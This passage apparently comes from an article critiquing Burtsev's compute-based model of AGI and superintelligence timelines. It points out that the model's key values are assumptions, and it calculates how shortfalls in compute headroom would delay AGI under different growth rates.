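All three hardware values and the strengths of the feedback are assumptions, not estimates. Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to match expert forecasts, so the model is not independent evidence for when AGI will arrive. He also assumes that effective compute grows by about 28 per cent a year (0.25 in natural-log terms) and that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. He defines superintelligence only as a higher level of capability.

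With a headroom of 0.75, the available compute has to grow by a third before AGI can run. At 28 per cent a year, that takes

ln(1 / 0.75) / 0.25 ≈ 1.15 years, or 14 months.

This growth rate is very low by recent standards. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, the same shortage would delay AGI by less than four months, and a headroom of 2 would cause no delay. But if AGI needed 1,000 times the available compute when the software was ready, closing the gap would take seven and a half years even at 2.5-fold growth, unless better software reduced the requirement in the meantime.
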